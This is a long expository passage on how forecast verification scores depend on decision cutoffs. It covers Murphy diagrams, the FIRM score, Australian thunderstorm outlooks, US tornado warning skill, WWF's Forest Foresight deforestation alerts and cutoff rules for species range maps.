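Other popular measures share CSI's problem. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, by Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, describes the Bureau's annual targets for fire weather warnings, which are a recall of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4 in each region. If recall is comfortably above its target late in the year but there have been too many false alarms, a forecaster's best strategy for meeting the targets would be to warn only when dangerous weather is almost certain.

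Equitable scores, which give every constant forecast the same expected result, create a different incentive. Under these scores, forecasting rain every day has the same expected score as forecasting dry weather every day. One of them, SEEPS, is now common in tests of rain forecasts from both physical and machine-learning models. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, found that the best forecast under SEEPS depends on the local climate as well as on the expected weather. Given the same probabilities for tomorrow's rain, SEEPS can favour a much wetter forecast in a dry place and a much drier one in a wet place. A model can therefore improve its score by shifting its forecasts in the rewarded direction, without any better information.

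### One cutoff at a time: elementary scores and Murphy diagrams

The Brier score is proper, but it combines all users into one number. To see how a forecast serves users with a particular cutoff, we need a proper score for that cutoff alone. The elementary score for a cutoff c is

- 2c for a false alarm,
- 2(1 − c) for a miss,
- 0 for a correct forecast.

These are double the penalties in the cost columns of the worked example. By that example's cost rule, "yes" is the better choice exactly when the probability is above c, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Some false reports don't worsen it either, since 21% and 90% both give a "yes" at a cutoff of 0.2. Statisticians therefore call the elementary score proper but not strictly proper.

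A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score against the cutoff. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) named it in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. Lower curves are better, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of x is a false alarm at every cutoff c below x, and the penalties of 2c add up to x². If it does happen, the forecast is a miss at every cutoff from x upwards, and the penalties of 2(1 − c) add up to (1 − x)².

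Other proper scores are weighted areas under the same curve. The logarithmic score, for example, weights cutoffs of 1% and 99% about 25 times as heavily as 50%. So a forecast whose curve is never above a competitor's is at least as good under every proper score.

In the simulation, Ideal's curve is the lowest at all cutoffs up to 50%, and no other curve goes below it after that. At a cutoff of 20%, users of Ideal act in 22% of cases, users of Over in 51% and users of Under in 0.8%. The elementary scores are 0.168 for Ideal, 0.200 for Over and 0.196 for Under. Never acting would also score 0.200, so acting on Over's forecasts at this cutoff is no better than ignoring them. Jitter scores better than both Over and Under around this cutoff. Above 50%, Ideal and Under have identical curves because neither ever forecasts more than 50%.

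Murphy curves can cross, and their crossings have a clear meaning, unlike those of the F1 curves in the worked example. Each cutoff stands for users who act at that probability, with errors weighted by how much they harm those users. If the curves cross at 40%, users who act below 40% should prefer a different forecast from users who act above it, and some pairs of proper scores will rank the forecasts in opposite orders.

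Dimitriadis and Gneiting give an example from daily solar flare forecasts in 2016 and 2017. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin did better at cutoffs up to about 0.3, and one from the Korean Space Weather Agency did better above 0.5. The Korean forecast has the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score is infinitely bad, which happens when a forecast gives zero probability to an event that occurs.

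### What the meteorologists' edits did

For the day-ahead forecasts over the tropical seas, the Official and AutoFcst curves also cross. Official was worse than AutoFcst at cutoffs between 22% and 29%, with a sharp peak in its curve at 28%. At all other cutoffs it was as good or better.

The reason is how the meteorologists edit the grid. First, they change it as little as possible to match the day's outlook. If the outlook for an area is "thunderstorms possible", they lower a 45% cell to 29%, just below the boundary for "likely". Then, over most of the tropics in summer, they raise the thunderstorm probability to at least 30% wherever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, which puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. Finally, they smooth the edges that these changes leave.

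Loveday and colleagues attribute the peak to the cap below 30%. The cap explains why Official did better at higher cutoffs, because AutoFcst had too many high probabilities and lowering them removed false alarms. But it can't fully explain the loss below 30%, since a user with a cutoff of 25% acts on a forecast of 29% just as on one of 45%. Raising a cell from 15% to 30%, however, changes the decision of everyone with a cutoff in between, in a region where the probabilities were already too high. The second edit therefore seems the more likely cause, perhaps together with the smoothing.

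F1 at a single cutoff would show only a small part of this. The highest F1 would show none of it, since each forecast could use a cutoff where the problem doesn't appear. The Bureau's verification software, Jive, now includes Murphy diagrams. Its developers find them particularly useful for comparing systems at cutoffs that matter to users, according to *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024).

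### Testing a difference at many cutoffs

Two curves are never exactly equal, so the next step is to check whether a gap between them could be due to chance. One large storm system covers many neighbouring cells and can last for days, so treating each of a map's thousands of cells as a separate test would make the uncertainty look far too small.

Loveday and colleagues first average the difference in elementary scores over all cells in the region, which gives one number per day, or about 90 for the summer. They then use a version of the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the average of these daily numbers differs significantly from zero, allowing for similarity between consecutive days. Official was significantly better than AutoFcst at a cutoff of 9.5% and at cutoffs from 30% to 53%, but the difference at 29.5% was not significant.

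The resulting confidence bands hold for one cutoff at a time, as do those of Ehm and colleagues. A reader who scans a hundred cutoffs for a significant gap has much more than a 5% chance of finding one by luck. This is a good reason to choose the important cutoffs in advance, and the Bureau could use the boundaries of its outlook.

Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, offer a test for the whole curve. To test the claim that forecast A is at least as good as B at every cutoff, they find the cutoff where A does worst compared with B. They then randomly flip the signs of the individual score differences many times to see how large the worst gap gets by chance. The method needs few assumptions about the data, although its one-sided version rests on an inequality they conjectured but did not prove. On a map, it would make sense to flip all the signs for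 a given day together, because cells on the same day share the same weather.

### Comparing an outlook with a probability map

The outlook has only three categories, so a Murphy diagram of it is not possible at every cutoff. Its two boundaries are still cutoffs, and the FIRM score (for FIxed Risk Multicategorical) adds up the elementary scores at those two. Because the Bureau rounds its probabilities to whole percentages, "10% or more" means the same as "above 9.5%", and the researchers use cutoffs of 9.5% and 29.5%. With equal weight on both, each cell gets one of these penalties:

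| Outlook category | No lightning | Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| Nil thunderstorm | 0 | 3.22 |
| Thunderstorms possible | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| Thunderstorms likely | 0.78 | 0 |

A team that believes the probability is 20% gets the best expected score by choosing "possible", which the category definitions also require. To compare a probability map with the outlook, the researchers put each cell of the map into one of the same three categories and score it the same way.

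Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths originally designed FIRM for warnings with several event thresholds, such as 50 mm and 100 mm of rain, and the same probability cutoff for each. The Bureau also uses it for heatwave warnings. According to *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), the Bureau decided that misses and false alarms should count equally for these warnings, which implies a cutoff of 50%.

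Sweeping the cutoff for the probability map alone would be unfair to the outlook. The outlook gives two points on a performance diagram, while the map gives a whole curve. Comparing the outlook with the best point on that curve means choosing the map's cutoff after the outcomes are known. The outlook team had to choose its cutoffs in advance, and chose them to suit emergency services rather than to maximize CSI.

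*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* uses FIRM to compare an automated rainfall forecast with the official, hand-edited one at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The comparison penalised a miss three times as much as a false alarm, so both systems had to warn at a probability of 25%.

| | Automated forecast | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean penalty at a cutoff of 25% | 0.0072 | 0.0074 |
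| Cutoff that worked best in hindsight | 16% | 34% |
| Mean penalty at that cutoff | about 0.0070 | about 0.0069 |

The automated forecast was slightly ahead at the 25% cutoff, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The official forecast leads by 0.0003 if only it gets its best cutoff, and the automated one leads by 0.0004 if only it does. When both do, they are almost equal. A researcher who tuned just one of them could therefore have put either forecast ahead.

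For the thunderstorm outlooks, the researchers held every system to the same two cutoffs. Negative numbers mean that the specialist team did better.

| Outlook team compared with | Difference in mean FIRM score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official | −0.057 | −0.075 to −0.040 |
| AutoFcst | −0.054 | −0.071 to −0.036 |
| CalTS-New | 0.001 | −0.015 to 0.017 |

The lead over Official is large, equal to the penalty for wrongly choosing "likely" instead of "nil" in about 7 of every 100 cells. It is also surprising, because the meteorologists adjust the official grid to agree with the outlook. If they stopped there, the two would fall into the same categories and score the same. The gap must therefore come from the later steps of raising cells to 30% and smoothing, which fits the loss just below 30% in the Murphy diagram.

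The tie with CalTS-New is more encouraging for automation than it may look, because the team had a few more hours to look at new information and could use observations. But the Bureau ran CalTS-New after the summer, and the system's developers designed it partly to correct the known bias in these waters.

The choice of score also changes which of the two older grids ranks higher. Official has the better Brier score for the day ahead, while AutoFcst is marginally better on FIRM, because the official edits make the forecast worse at one of FIRM's two cutoffs. If the boundary for "likely" were 35%, Official would beat AutoFcst however the two cutoffs were weighted.

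### Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination

One forecast may have a better Brier score than another because its probabilities are better calibrated or because it discriminates better. Poor calibration is often easy to fix, while poor discrimination usually calls for a better model. To separate the two, Loveday and colleagues recalibrate each forecast and see how much its score improves.

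The method, isotonic regression, replaces each forecast probability with the observed frequency of the event, but a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected value. Where the observed frequencies break this order, the method merges neighbouring groups. On the 20-cell valley map, the one cell at 0.4 flooded and the one at 0.5 stayed dry, so the method merges them and gives both 0.5. The two cells at 0.3 also get 0.5, because one of them flooded. Every cell above 0.5 flooded and gets 1, and every cell below 0.3 stayed dry and gets 0.

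Three Brier scores are then enough for the split:

| Valley forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.083 |
| Recalibrated | 0.050 |
| Base rate (0.25) in every cell | 0.188 |

Miscalibration is what recalibration gains, 0.083 − 0.050 = 0.033. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast is than the base rate, 0.188 − 0.050 = 0.138. The score of the base-rate forecast is called uncertainty, and it depends only on the events. So

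score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

which here is 0.033 − 0.138 + 0.188 = 0.083. In the simulation, Ideal, Under and Over all have a discrimination of 0.009, and their miscalibration is 0, 0.006 and 0.025. The same split works for FIRM or any other proper score.

Over the tropical seas, AutoFcst had a worse Brier score than the best constant forecast at every lead time from one to seven days, and Official scored about the same as the constant. The meteorologists had mainly improved the calibration and did little to separate stormy places from quiet ones. CalTS-New was better calibrated, separated stormy places from quiet ones better, and beat the constant at all lead times. The best constant is a demanding benchmark because nobody knows it until the summer is over. This region was also the hardest. In eight other areas around Australia, all three systems beat both the constant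 and a long-term average for the place and date.

The split also changes how we should read the crossing solar flare curves. The Dublin forecast had more miscalibration than the Korean one (0.034 against 0.007) but also more discrimination (0.052 against 0.035). After recalibration, its Brier score would be about 0.16 and the Korean forecast's about 0.18, which would reverse their overall ranking. Dimitriadis and Gneiting also prove that when two forecasts are both calibrated, their Murphy curves cross exactly as often as their ROC curves. So if the Murphy curves still cross after recalibration, the forecasts really do differ in where they discriminate well.

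Isotonic regression follows the data so closely that it can overfit small samples. It changed the valley map's 0.6 to 1 because a single cell flooded, so much of that map's miscalibration may be due to chance. Loveday and colleagues fit one correction for the whole region instead of one per cell, and they use it only as a diagnostic. Anyone who wanted to issue the corrected probabilities would have to test them on other data.

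They use a block bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of each component. It builds 1,000 artificial summers by drawing blocks of neighbouring cells and consecutive days from the real one, and repeats the split on each. The blocks keep storms mostly intact. A block's length in each dimension is the square root of that dimension's full length, which gives about nine or ten days in time. The researchers caution that the resulting intervals describe the miscalibration or discrimination of one system. Testing whether one system beats another requires an interval for the difference in their scores.

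Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, developed tests for differences in the individual components of a score. They replace isotonic regression with a straight-line correction, because it overfits less and because statisticians don't yet know how isotonic estimates behave in large samples of time series. The tests can find differences that a comparison of total scores misses. For example, professional forecasters and consumers in the United States often didn't differ significantly in their average scores for predicting inflation. Their calibration was also similar, but the professionals were significantly better at discrimination.

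### What performance diagrams are good for

Loveday and colleagues still recommend performance diagrams, along with the highest CSI and the area under the precision–recall curve, as measures of discrimination. For a research group choosing which model to develop further, a forecast's potential after recalibration can matter more than its current probabilities.

If two forecasts are recalibrated by isotonic regression and one has a precision–recall curve that is never below the other's, then its ROC curve is never below the other's either, its Murphy curve is never above it, and its discrimination is at least as high under every proper score. CalTS-New had this kind of lead over both other systems, so it ranks first for discrimination on all the diagrams. The recalibrated curves of Official and AutoFcst cross, so different summary numbers can rank those two systems differently. For rare events,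 precision–recall curves may also show differences more clearly than ROC curves, which include the many correct "no" forecasts.

This advice matters for new AI models too. Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Knob*, studied models that predict radar images of storms a short time ahead. Developers often compare these models by CSI for the most intense storms, using the intensity that defines the event as the cutoff for a "yes" forecast. A model that predicts storms in the right places but slightly too weak therefore gets many misses.

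The researchers corrected each model with the same method, which matches the distribution of predicted intensities to the observed one. They fitted it on storms that they left out of the test. The correction can't change where a model predicts the highest intensities, so any gain comes from calibration. After the correction, 64 of 450 comparisons between pairs of systems reversed.

In one case, two separately trained versions of the same model differed by 29.5% in CSI. After calibration, the version that had been behind was 5.3% ahead. Another developer had added a second stage to a model to sharpen its storms, and reported a higher CSI for extreme storms. Calibrating both the plain and two-stage models removed 88% to 106% of that gain, depending on the method. The plain model had forecast only about a sixth as many extreme blocks as occurred, and calibration raised its CSI by 80%. The two-stage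 model already forecast about the right number, and its CSI fell by 3%.

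## Tornado warnings and deforestation alerts: choosing between misses and false alarms

The Australian thunderstorm forecasts were probabilities, so researchers could score them at any cutoff. A tornado warning is a yes-or-no forecast, issued after the forecaster has applied a cutoff that nobody records. A year of warnings therefore gives only one value of precision and one of recall. If both change the next year, forecasters may have become better or worse at recognising tornadoes, or they may just be warning more or less readily.

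### Thirty years of US tornado warnings

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, tried to tell these explanations apart for 1986 to 2016. They counted a tornado as a hit only if the warning came before touchdown. The table shows the percentage of tornadoes that were hits each year, with decades as rows and the last digit of the year as columns.

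| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | | | | | | | 26 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| 1990s | 37 | 33 | 38 | 35 | 40 | 53 | 51 | 51 | 58 | 63 |
| 2000s | 56 | 62 | 67 | 72 | 69 | 67 | 66 | 68 | 67 | 61 |
| 2010s | 65 | 70 | 63 | 53 | 47 | 53 | 50 | | | |

The National Weather Service's official detection figures are higher. Until October 2007, the agency also counted warnings issued while the tornado was already on the ground. That method would have raised the 2014 figure from 47% to 59%. Since October 2007, the agency has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the share of segments that had a warning.

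The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no tornado, changed much less. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) gives ratios of 76%, 74% and 77% for fiscal years 2003 to 2005. The ratio was still near 75% in 2008–11, then fell in 2012, the same year detection began to drop.

### Separating skill from the cutoff

Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory to model a forecaster who turns everything known about a storm into one number, the strength of the evidence for a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to have higher numbers than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster warns when the number is above a cutoff.

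The simplest version assumes that both groups follow bell curves (normal distributions) with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime). It measures how well the warning system tells the two kinds of storm apart. Raising the cutoff reduces both hits and false alarms but doesn't change d′, which follows from a single record:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

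Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Unlike the false alarm ratio, the false alarm rate requires a count of correct "no" cases. Nobody has that count for tornadoes, because it's unclear how many quiet afternoons to include. Brooks and Correia assume that a tornado occurs in one in ten of the cases forecasters seriously consider.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such storms are tornadic and d′ is 1.2, within the range of 1 to 1.35 that Brooks and Correia estimate for 2008–11. The evidence averages 0 for ordinary storms and 1.2 for tornadic ones. Two forecasters have the same skill but use different cutoffs.

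| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the evidence | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Hits | 66 | 54 |
| False alarms | 191 | 122 |
| Misses | 34 | 46 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Precision | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| False alarm rate | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| d′ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| F2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

B scores higher on F1 and A scores higher on F2, although neither forecaster knows more than the other. The invented records resemble the real ones, in which recall averaged 0.66 in 2008–11 and 0.53 in 2012–16.

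Going from A to B removes 69 false alarms and 12 correct warnings. This is worthwhile for anyone who considers a miss less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that estimates the costs of the two errors for tornadoes.

Recall falls by 0.12, but the false alarm ratio falls by only 0.05. Brooks and Correia get a similar result from their model, in which recall changes about twice as much as the false alarm ratio under 2008–11 conditions. Of the warnings that a stricter forecaster drops, 15% are correct, compared with 26% of all A's warnings, so dropping them improves precision only a little.

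### Which changes were skill

| Period | Brooks and Correia's reading |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Skill rose, most likely because of the new Doppler radars |
| Late 1990s | The cutoff fell, so recall rose a lot with little change in the false alarm ratio |
| Early 2000s | Skill rose again |
| October 2007 | Warnings for parts of counties replaced warnings for whole counties, with little effect on either |
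| From 2012 | The cutoff rose and skill stayed about the same |

The evidence for the last row is fairly strong. The mix of weak and violent tornadoes hardly changed, and that small change explains less than a tenth of the drop in recall. The years after 2011 had fewer large outbreaks, which, judging by past experience, should have increased both false alarms and misses. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which forecasters were not under similar pressure to reduce, showed little or no change in 2012.

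Brooks and Correia link the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. That year, National Weather Service forecasters in Birmingham, Alabama, also stepped up research on reducing false alarms without losing detection or lead time. By contrast, when the agency explained why it was missing its false-alarm target for 2005, it wrote that emergency managers and the media would tolerate more false alarms in return for better detection and longer lead times.

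The service also shortened its default warning from 45 to 30 minutes around 2012. A shorter warning leaves less time for a tornado to appear, so the change probably led to fewer hits and turned some correct warnings into false alarms. It therefore can't explain why false alarms fell.

In the most recent outside evaluation, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) cite the higher cutoff as an explanation from the literature but could not determine why detection had declined. They found that the service had met its false-alarm goal (at most 71%) in 9 of 12 years since 2011, but had consistently missed its goals for detection (at least 72%) and lead time (at least 13 minutes). In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Alan Gerard (2026), a former government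 meteorologist, blames lost skill, arguing that the agency stopped treating warnings as its top priority and let training dwindle. Lost skill at an unchanged cutoff would normally mean a higher false alarm ratio, so this explanation doesn't fit the sudden change in 2012 well. Lost skill could still have contributed since then, because Brooks and Correia's data end in 2016.

We can also use d′ to check whether a target is achievable. In *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, Brooks recalls being asked in the early 2000s whether it was reasonable to aim for 80% detection with 50% false alarms. If one case in ten is tornadic, this target requires a d′ of about 2.2, nearly twice that of our two records, so changing the cutoff could not achieve it.

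### What a single point can't show

Glahn (2005), a Weather Service scientist, criticised an earlier version of this analysis for depending on the assumed share of tornadic cases. He pointed out that deciding which situations are difficult enough to count is separate from deciding whether to warn in them, and the first decision could have changed over the years instead of the second. Brooks and Correia accept that their assumed share of 0.1 is arbitrary. They consider values as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2 unlikely, and say that the choice affects the size of d′ but not the overall pattern.

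For small changes the pattern can depend on it too. Here is d′ for the two records under different assumptions:

| Assumed share of tornadic cases | d′, record A | d′, record B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Going from A to B looks like a slight loss of skill at 0.05 and a gain at 0.2. Larger changes are safer to interpret. For example, d′ rises under all three assumptions if recall rises from 27% to 63%, as it did between 1989 and 1999, and the false alarm ratio stays at 75%.

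Glahn preferred measures that don't need the missing count, such as CSI, which rose from about 0.13 in 1986 to 0.23 in 2003, an increase too large to dismiss. But CSI also depends on the cutoff, and it is slightly higher for record B (0.24) than for record A (0.23).

The equal spreads are also an assumption, and Brooks's later work considers cases where one group's spread is twice the other's. Three hypothetical warning systems all start with record A's recall and false alarm rate, and raising each system's cutoff lowers its false alarm rate from 0.21 to 0.14.

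| Spread of evidence for tornadic storms | New recall | d′ from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of other storms | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| Equal | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Twice that of other storms | 0.60 | 1.35 |

None of the three systems gained or lost skill, but an analyst who assumed equal spreads would infer a loss from the first row and a gain from the last. The starting record doesn't show which system produced it. Data from several years at different cutoffs help only if skill was constant over those years, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. The national figures also combine 122 local offices, and Bewley and colleagues found large differences between offices in both detection and false alarms.

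Forecasters could settle this by recording probabilities before they decide whether to warn. The agency that runs the Weather Service told the evaluators that it is working to put probability information into its warning software. With enough recorded probabilities, researchers could draw the whole curve and see where forecasters' decisions fall on it.

### Choosing the weight b

The Weather Service has separate goals for detection and false alarms. An organisation that tunes its cutoff to an F-score has only one goal, and its choice of b determines its position on the curve. The next table shows the position that maximises each score for a tornado service with a d′ of 1.2, if one case in ten is tornadic.

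| Score to maximise | Recall | Precision | Warnings per 100 tornadoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 317 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 140 |
| F0.5 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 58 |

Maximising F0.5 would leave almost three quarters of tornadoes without a warning, which no public weather service could defend. But F0.5 is the main score for Forest Foresight, a WWF Netherlands programme that predicts each month where in the tropics deforestation will happen over the next six months. According to its *Technical Deep Dive*, Forest Foresight divides the land into cells about 410 metres wide and uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The inputs include recent satellite alerts of forest loss, roads, slopes and the distance to palm oil mills.

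The people who act on the predictions have to travel to the forest. The system groups neighbouring alerts, and local teams plan field investigations on a dashboard. WWF-NL's *Forest Foresight* describes its use in Gabon, where it covers about 65,000 km² of national parks, protected wetlands and logging concessions, and where the national space agency now runs the model itself. Users there reported 34 interventions against illegal deforestation in six months. The park agency says it stopped illegal mining in one area and saved 30 hectares of forest.

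Forest Foresight's *Our Classification Metrics* explains that it uses F0.5 because finding deforestation accurately may matter more than finding all of it. It doesn't say how much harm each kind of error does, but the reasoning makes sense for patrols. A false alert can send a team to the wrong place when it could have gone to a real threat, and a team that can't visit every threatened place loses little if the map leaves some out. Misses matter more for tornado warnings, because a missed tornado can kill people, while a false warning makes them spend some time in a shelter.

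### One deforestation model, two rankings

Suppose a calibrated deforestation model covers 10,000 cells, of which 500 will lose forest. A user can apply a strict cutoff of 0.5 or a loose one of 0.25.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 300 | 700 |
| Correct alerts | 210 | 350 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| F0.5 | **0.62** | 0.53 |
| F1 | 0.53 | **0.58** |
| F2 | 0.46 | **0.65** |

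The strict map scores higher on F0.5 but lower on F1 and F2, and the ranking switches at b = 0.77. The loose map finds 140 more clearings but also raises 260 more false alarms. An agency with enough staff might accept this, but one that can check only 300 cells would do better with the strict map, whatever the F-score.

WWF-NL has made this choice for many of its users by limiting one of its public maps, *ForestForesight_predictions*, to values from 0.5 to 1, because 0.5 gave the best trade-off between precision and recall. By the rule from the worked example, the best cutoff for a calibrated model is its best F0.5 divided by 1.25. One of the Forest Foresight studies tried several other machine-learning methods on a region in Brazil, and none achieved an F0.5 above 0.62. Dividing 0.62 by 1.25 gives 0.496, close to the map's cutoff.

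However, a cutoff of 0.5 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, although F0.5 is supposed to favour precision. As with F1 and F2, the implied weights on the two errors depend on the model's skill. In a country where the best F0.5 was only 0.4, the best cutoff would be 0.32, and a miss would count about twice as much as a false alarm, which is the opposite of Forest Foresight's aim. WWF-NL also publishes a map with three risk levels and estimates the cutoffs separately for each country. If it sets them by maximising F0.5, patrols will get weaker evidence where the model is worse.

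Raising the model's skill has been difficult. The Forest Foresight team tested 15 new datasets on possible causes of deforestation and found no significant change in accuracy. Alerts of earlier forest loss remained by far the most important input. A study in Laos found that loss was hard to predict in places without earlier clearing. Google Research's *Forecasting the future of forests with AI* reports a similar result for a newer model, in which a version given only the history of forest change did as well as versions that used the full satellite images. Google has released its training and evaluation data as a benchmark, so other groups can compare their models on the same forests.

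WWF-NL's one-page summary also says that the system predicts forest loss with 80% accuracy. If this means accuracy over all cells, it is not very informative, because most cells lose no forest in six months. If it means precision, a model with an F0.5 of 0.62 would find only about a third of the cells that lose forest.

Patrols that prevent clearing can also lower the score. Forest Foresight checks its predictions against later satellite alerts, so when a patrol stops a predicted clearing, no alert follows and the prediction counts as a false alarm. If patrols using the strict map prevented 30 of its 210 correctly predicted clearings, its precision would fall from 0.70 to 0.60 and its F0.5 from 0.62 to 0.54. An evaluator could avoid this by scoring only areas where nobody acted on the predictions, though those areas may differ from the ones that patrols chose to visit.

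## Species range maps: where the cutoff comes from

Forest Foresight needs cutoffs for one kind of event, while ecologists may need them for thousands of species. Their species distribution models use past sightings, and often conditions such as climate, to estimate how likely each species is to be present in each place. Conservationists also need yes-or-no ranges, partly because the size of a species' range helps show whether it is threatened. The cutoff can change that size severalfold.

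Some of these models produce only an index of suitability. A higher value means better habitat, but 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of finding the species, so users can't derive the cutoff from how serious each kind of error is. They need a rule that compares the map with observations.

### The usual rules

Ecologists call the base rate "prevalence" and the share of places forecast as "yes" "predicted prevalence". The table applies five common rules to the calibrated 10,000-cell map from the worked example, where the species is present in 500 cells (5%).

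| Rule | Cutoff | "Yes" cells | Predicted prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 3% |
| Match the observed prevalence | 0.5 or 0.3 | 300 or 700 (equally close to 500) | 3% or 7% |
| Maximise kappa | 0.3 | 700 | 7% |
| Maximise F1 | 0.3 | 700 | 7% |
| Maximise sensitivity plus specificity | 0.15 | 1,700 | 17% |

With calibrated probabilities, a cutoff of 0.5 gives the fewest errors, but a rare species' predicted probability may not reach 0.5 anywhere. Choosing the cutoff so that predicted prevalence matches observed prevalence sets the frequency bias to 1, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. Kappa measures how far accuracy exceeds what the same number of "yes" cells would get if scattered at random. It gets close to F1 when correct "no" cells greatly outnumber all other cells.

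Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false alarm rate. Their sum minus 1 is the true skill statistic (TSS). On this map, a new "yes" cell with probability p adds p/500 to recall on average and takes (1 − p)/9,500 from specificity. The gain exceeds the loss whenever p is above 0.05, so the best cutoff for TSS is the base rate. This cutoff treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For a species present in one cell in a thousand, the ratio would be 999, and the predicted range would be very broad.

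### Thirteen trees in Utah

Freeman and Moisen (2008), in *A comparison of the performance of threshold criteria for binary classification*, compared the kappa and predicted prevalence given by 11 cutoff rules, using models of 13 tree species in the mountains of northern Utah. The choice of rule mattered most for species that were rare or had poor models. For these species, a cutoff of 0.5 sometimes gave a much lower kappa and too small a range. Matching the observed prevalence gave the least biased prevalence, as expected, and maximising kappa was a close second. These two rules also had the highest average kappa on independent test data.

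Freeman and Moisen's 2008 software paper, *PresenceAbsence*, shows how large the effect can be. It includes predictions from three kinds of model for 13 Utah tree species at 386 sites held out for validation. The last three columns give the share of sites with a "yes" at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Species | Sites with the species | Additive model | Decision tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quaking aspen | 30% | 25% | 28% | 25% |
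| Douglas-fir | 23% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Rocky Mountain juniper | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| White fir | 11% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Lodgepole pine | 11% | 13% | 13% | 10% |

Rarity alone doesn't explain the shortfalls, because lodgepole pine is as rare as white fir. The models discriminate very well for the pine, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but only moderately for the juniper, at 0.72 to 0.80. A model that only moderately separates good juniper sites from poor ones is unlikely to give any site a probability above 0.5.

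The boosted trees predicted white fir at 27% of sites with a cutoff of 0.1, 10% with 0.3 and 5% with 0.5. Kappa at these cutoffs was 0.40, 0.57 and 0.44. Accuracy was nearly the same at the last two cutoffs (0.92 and 0.91).

The rules also gave different cutoffs. For Gambel oak, which grew at 15% of sites, the cutoff for the boosted trees was 0.11 if recall had to equal specificity, 0.175 for the highest sum of the two, 0.265 for matching the observed prevalence, 0.30 for the highest kappa and about 0.45 for the highest accuracy. One rule could also give different cutoffs for different models of the same species. The sum of recall and specificity was highest at 0.30 for the additive model and 0.09 for the decision tree.

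Freeman and Moisen conclude that giving users the probability map may be best, since one map often serves several purposes.

### Range maps without confirmed absences

Most of these rules need places where someone looked for the species and didn't find it, but volunteers on platforms such as iNaturalist record only what they see. *Generating Binary Species Range Maps* (Dorm, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compares rules for this situation. It uses SINR, a neural network that learns the ranges of many species together, trained on iNaturalist sightings from a pool of 35.5 million covering 47,375 species. The resulting maps were scored against expert-drawn ranges for 2,418 species, over about two million cells worldwide. The score was the average of each species' F1, so a rare species counted as much as a common one.

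They tested rules of several kinds:

- The lowest-presence rule uses the lowest value that the model gives to any known sighting, so the range includes every sighting. One lost bird far from home can make that range enormous.
- Their own version ignores the lowest 5% of sightings.
- Random sampling invents absences at random places where nobody has reported the species, then tunes a cutoff for F1.
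- Target sampling invents them only where people have reported many other species.

The next table gives average F1, in per cent, for a model that uses only location and for one that also uses environmental conditions.

| Cutoff rule | Location only | Location and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction for the species | 37.7 | 42.5 |
| 0.5 for all species | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Lowest presence | 54.3 | 41.6 |
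| Best single cutoff (chosen on the expert maps) | 55.2 | 62.3 |
| Random sampling, five absences per presence | 58.1 | 58.5 |
| Target sampling | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Lowest presence, ignoring 5% | **60.8** | 60.2 |
| Best cutoff per species (chosen on the expert maps) | 67.2 | 73.0 |

Which model looks better depends on the cutoff rule. Under Dorm and colleagues' own rule, which ignores 5% of sightings, the location-only model scores slightly higher than the one with environmental data, even though the environmental model's best achievable score is almost six points higher. If the rule ignores 7.5% of sightings instead, the environmental model scores higher, 60.9 to 60.0.

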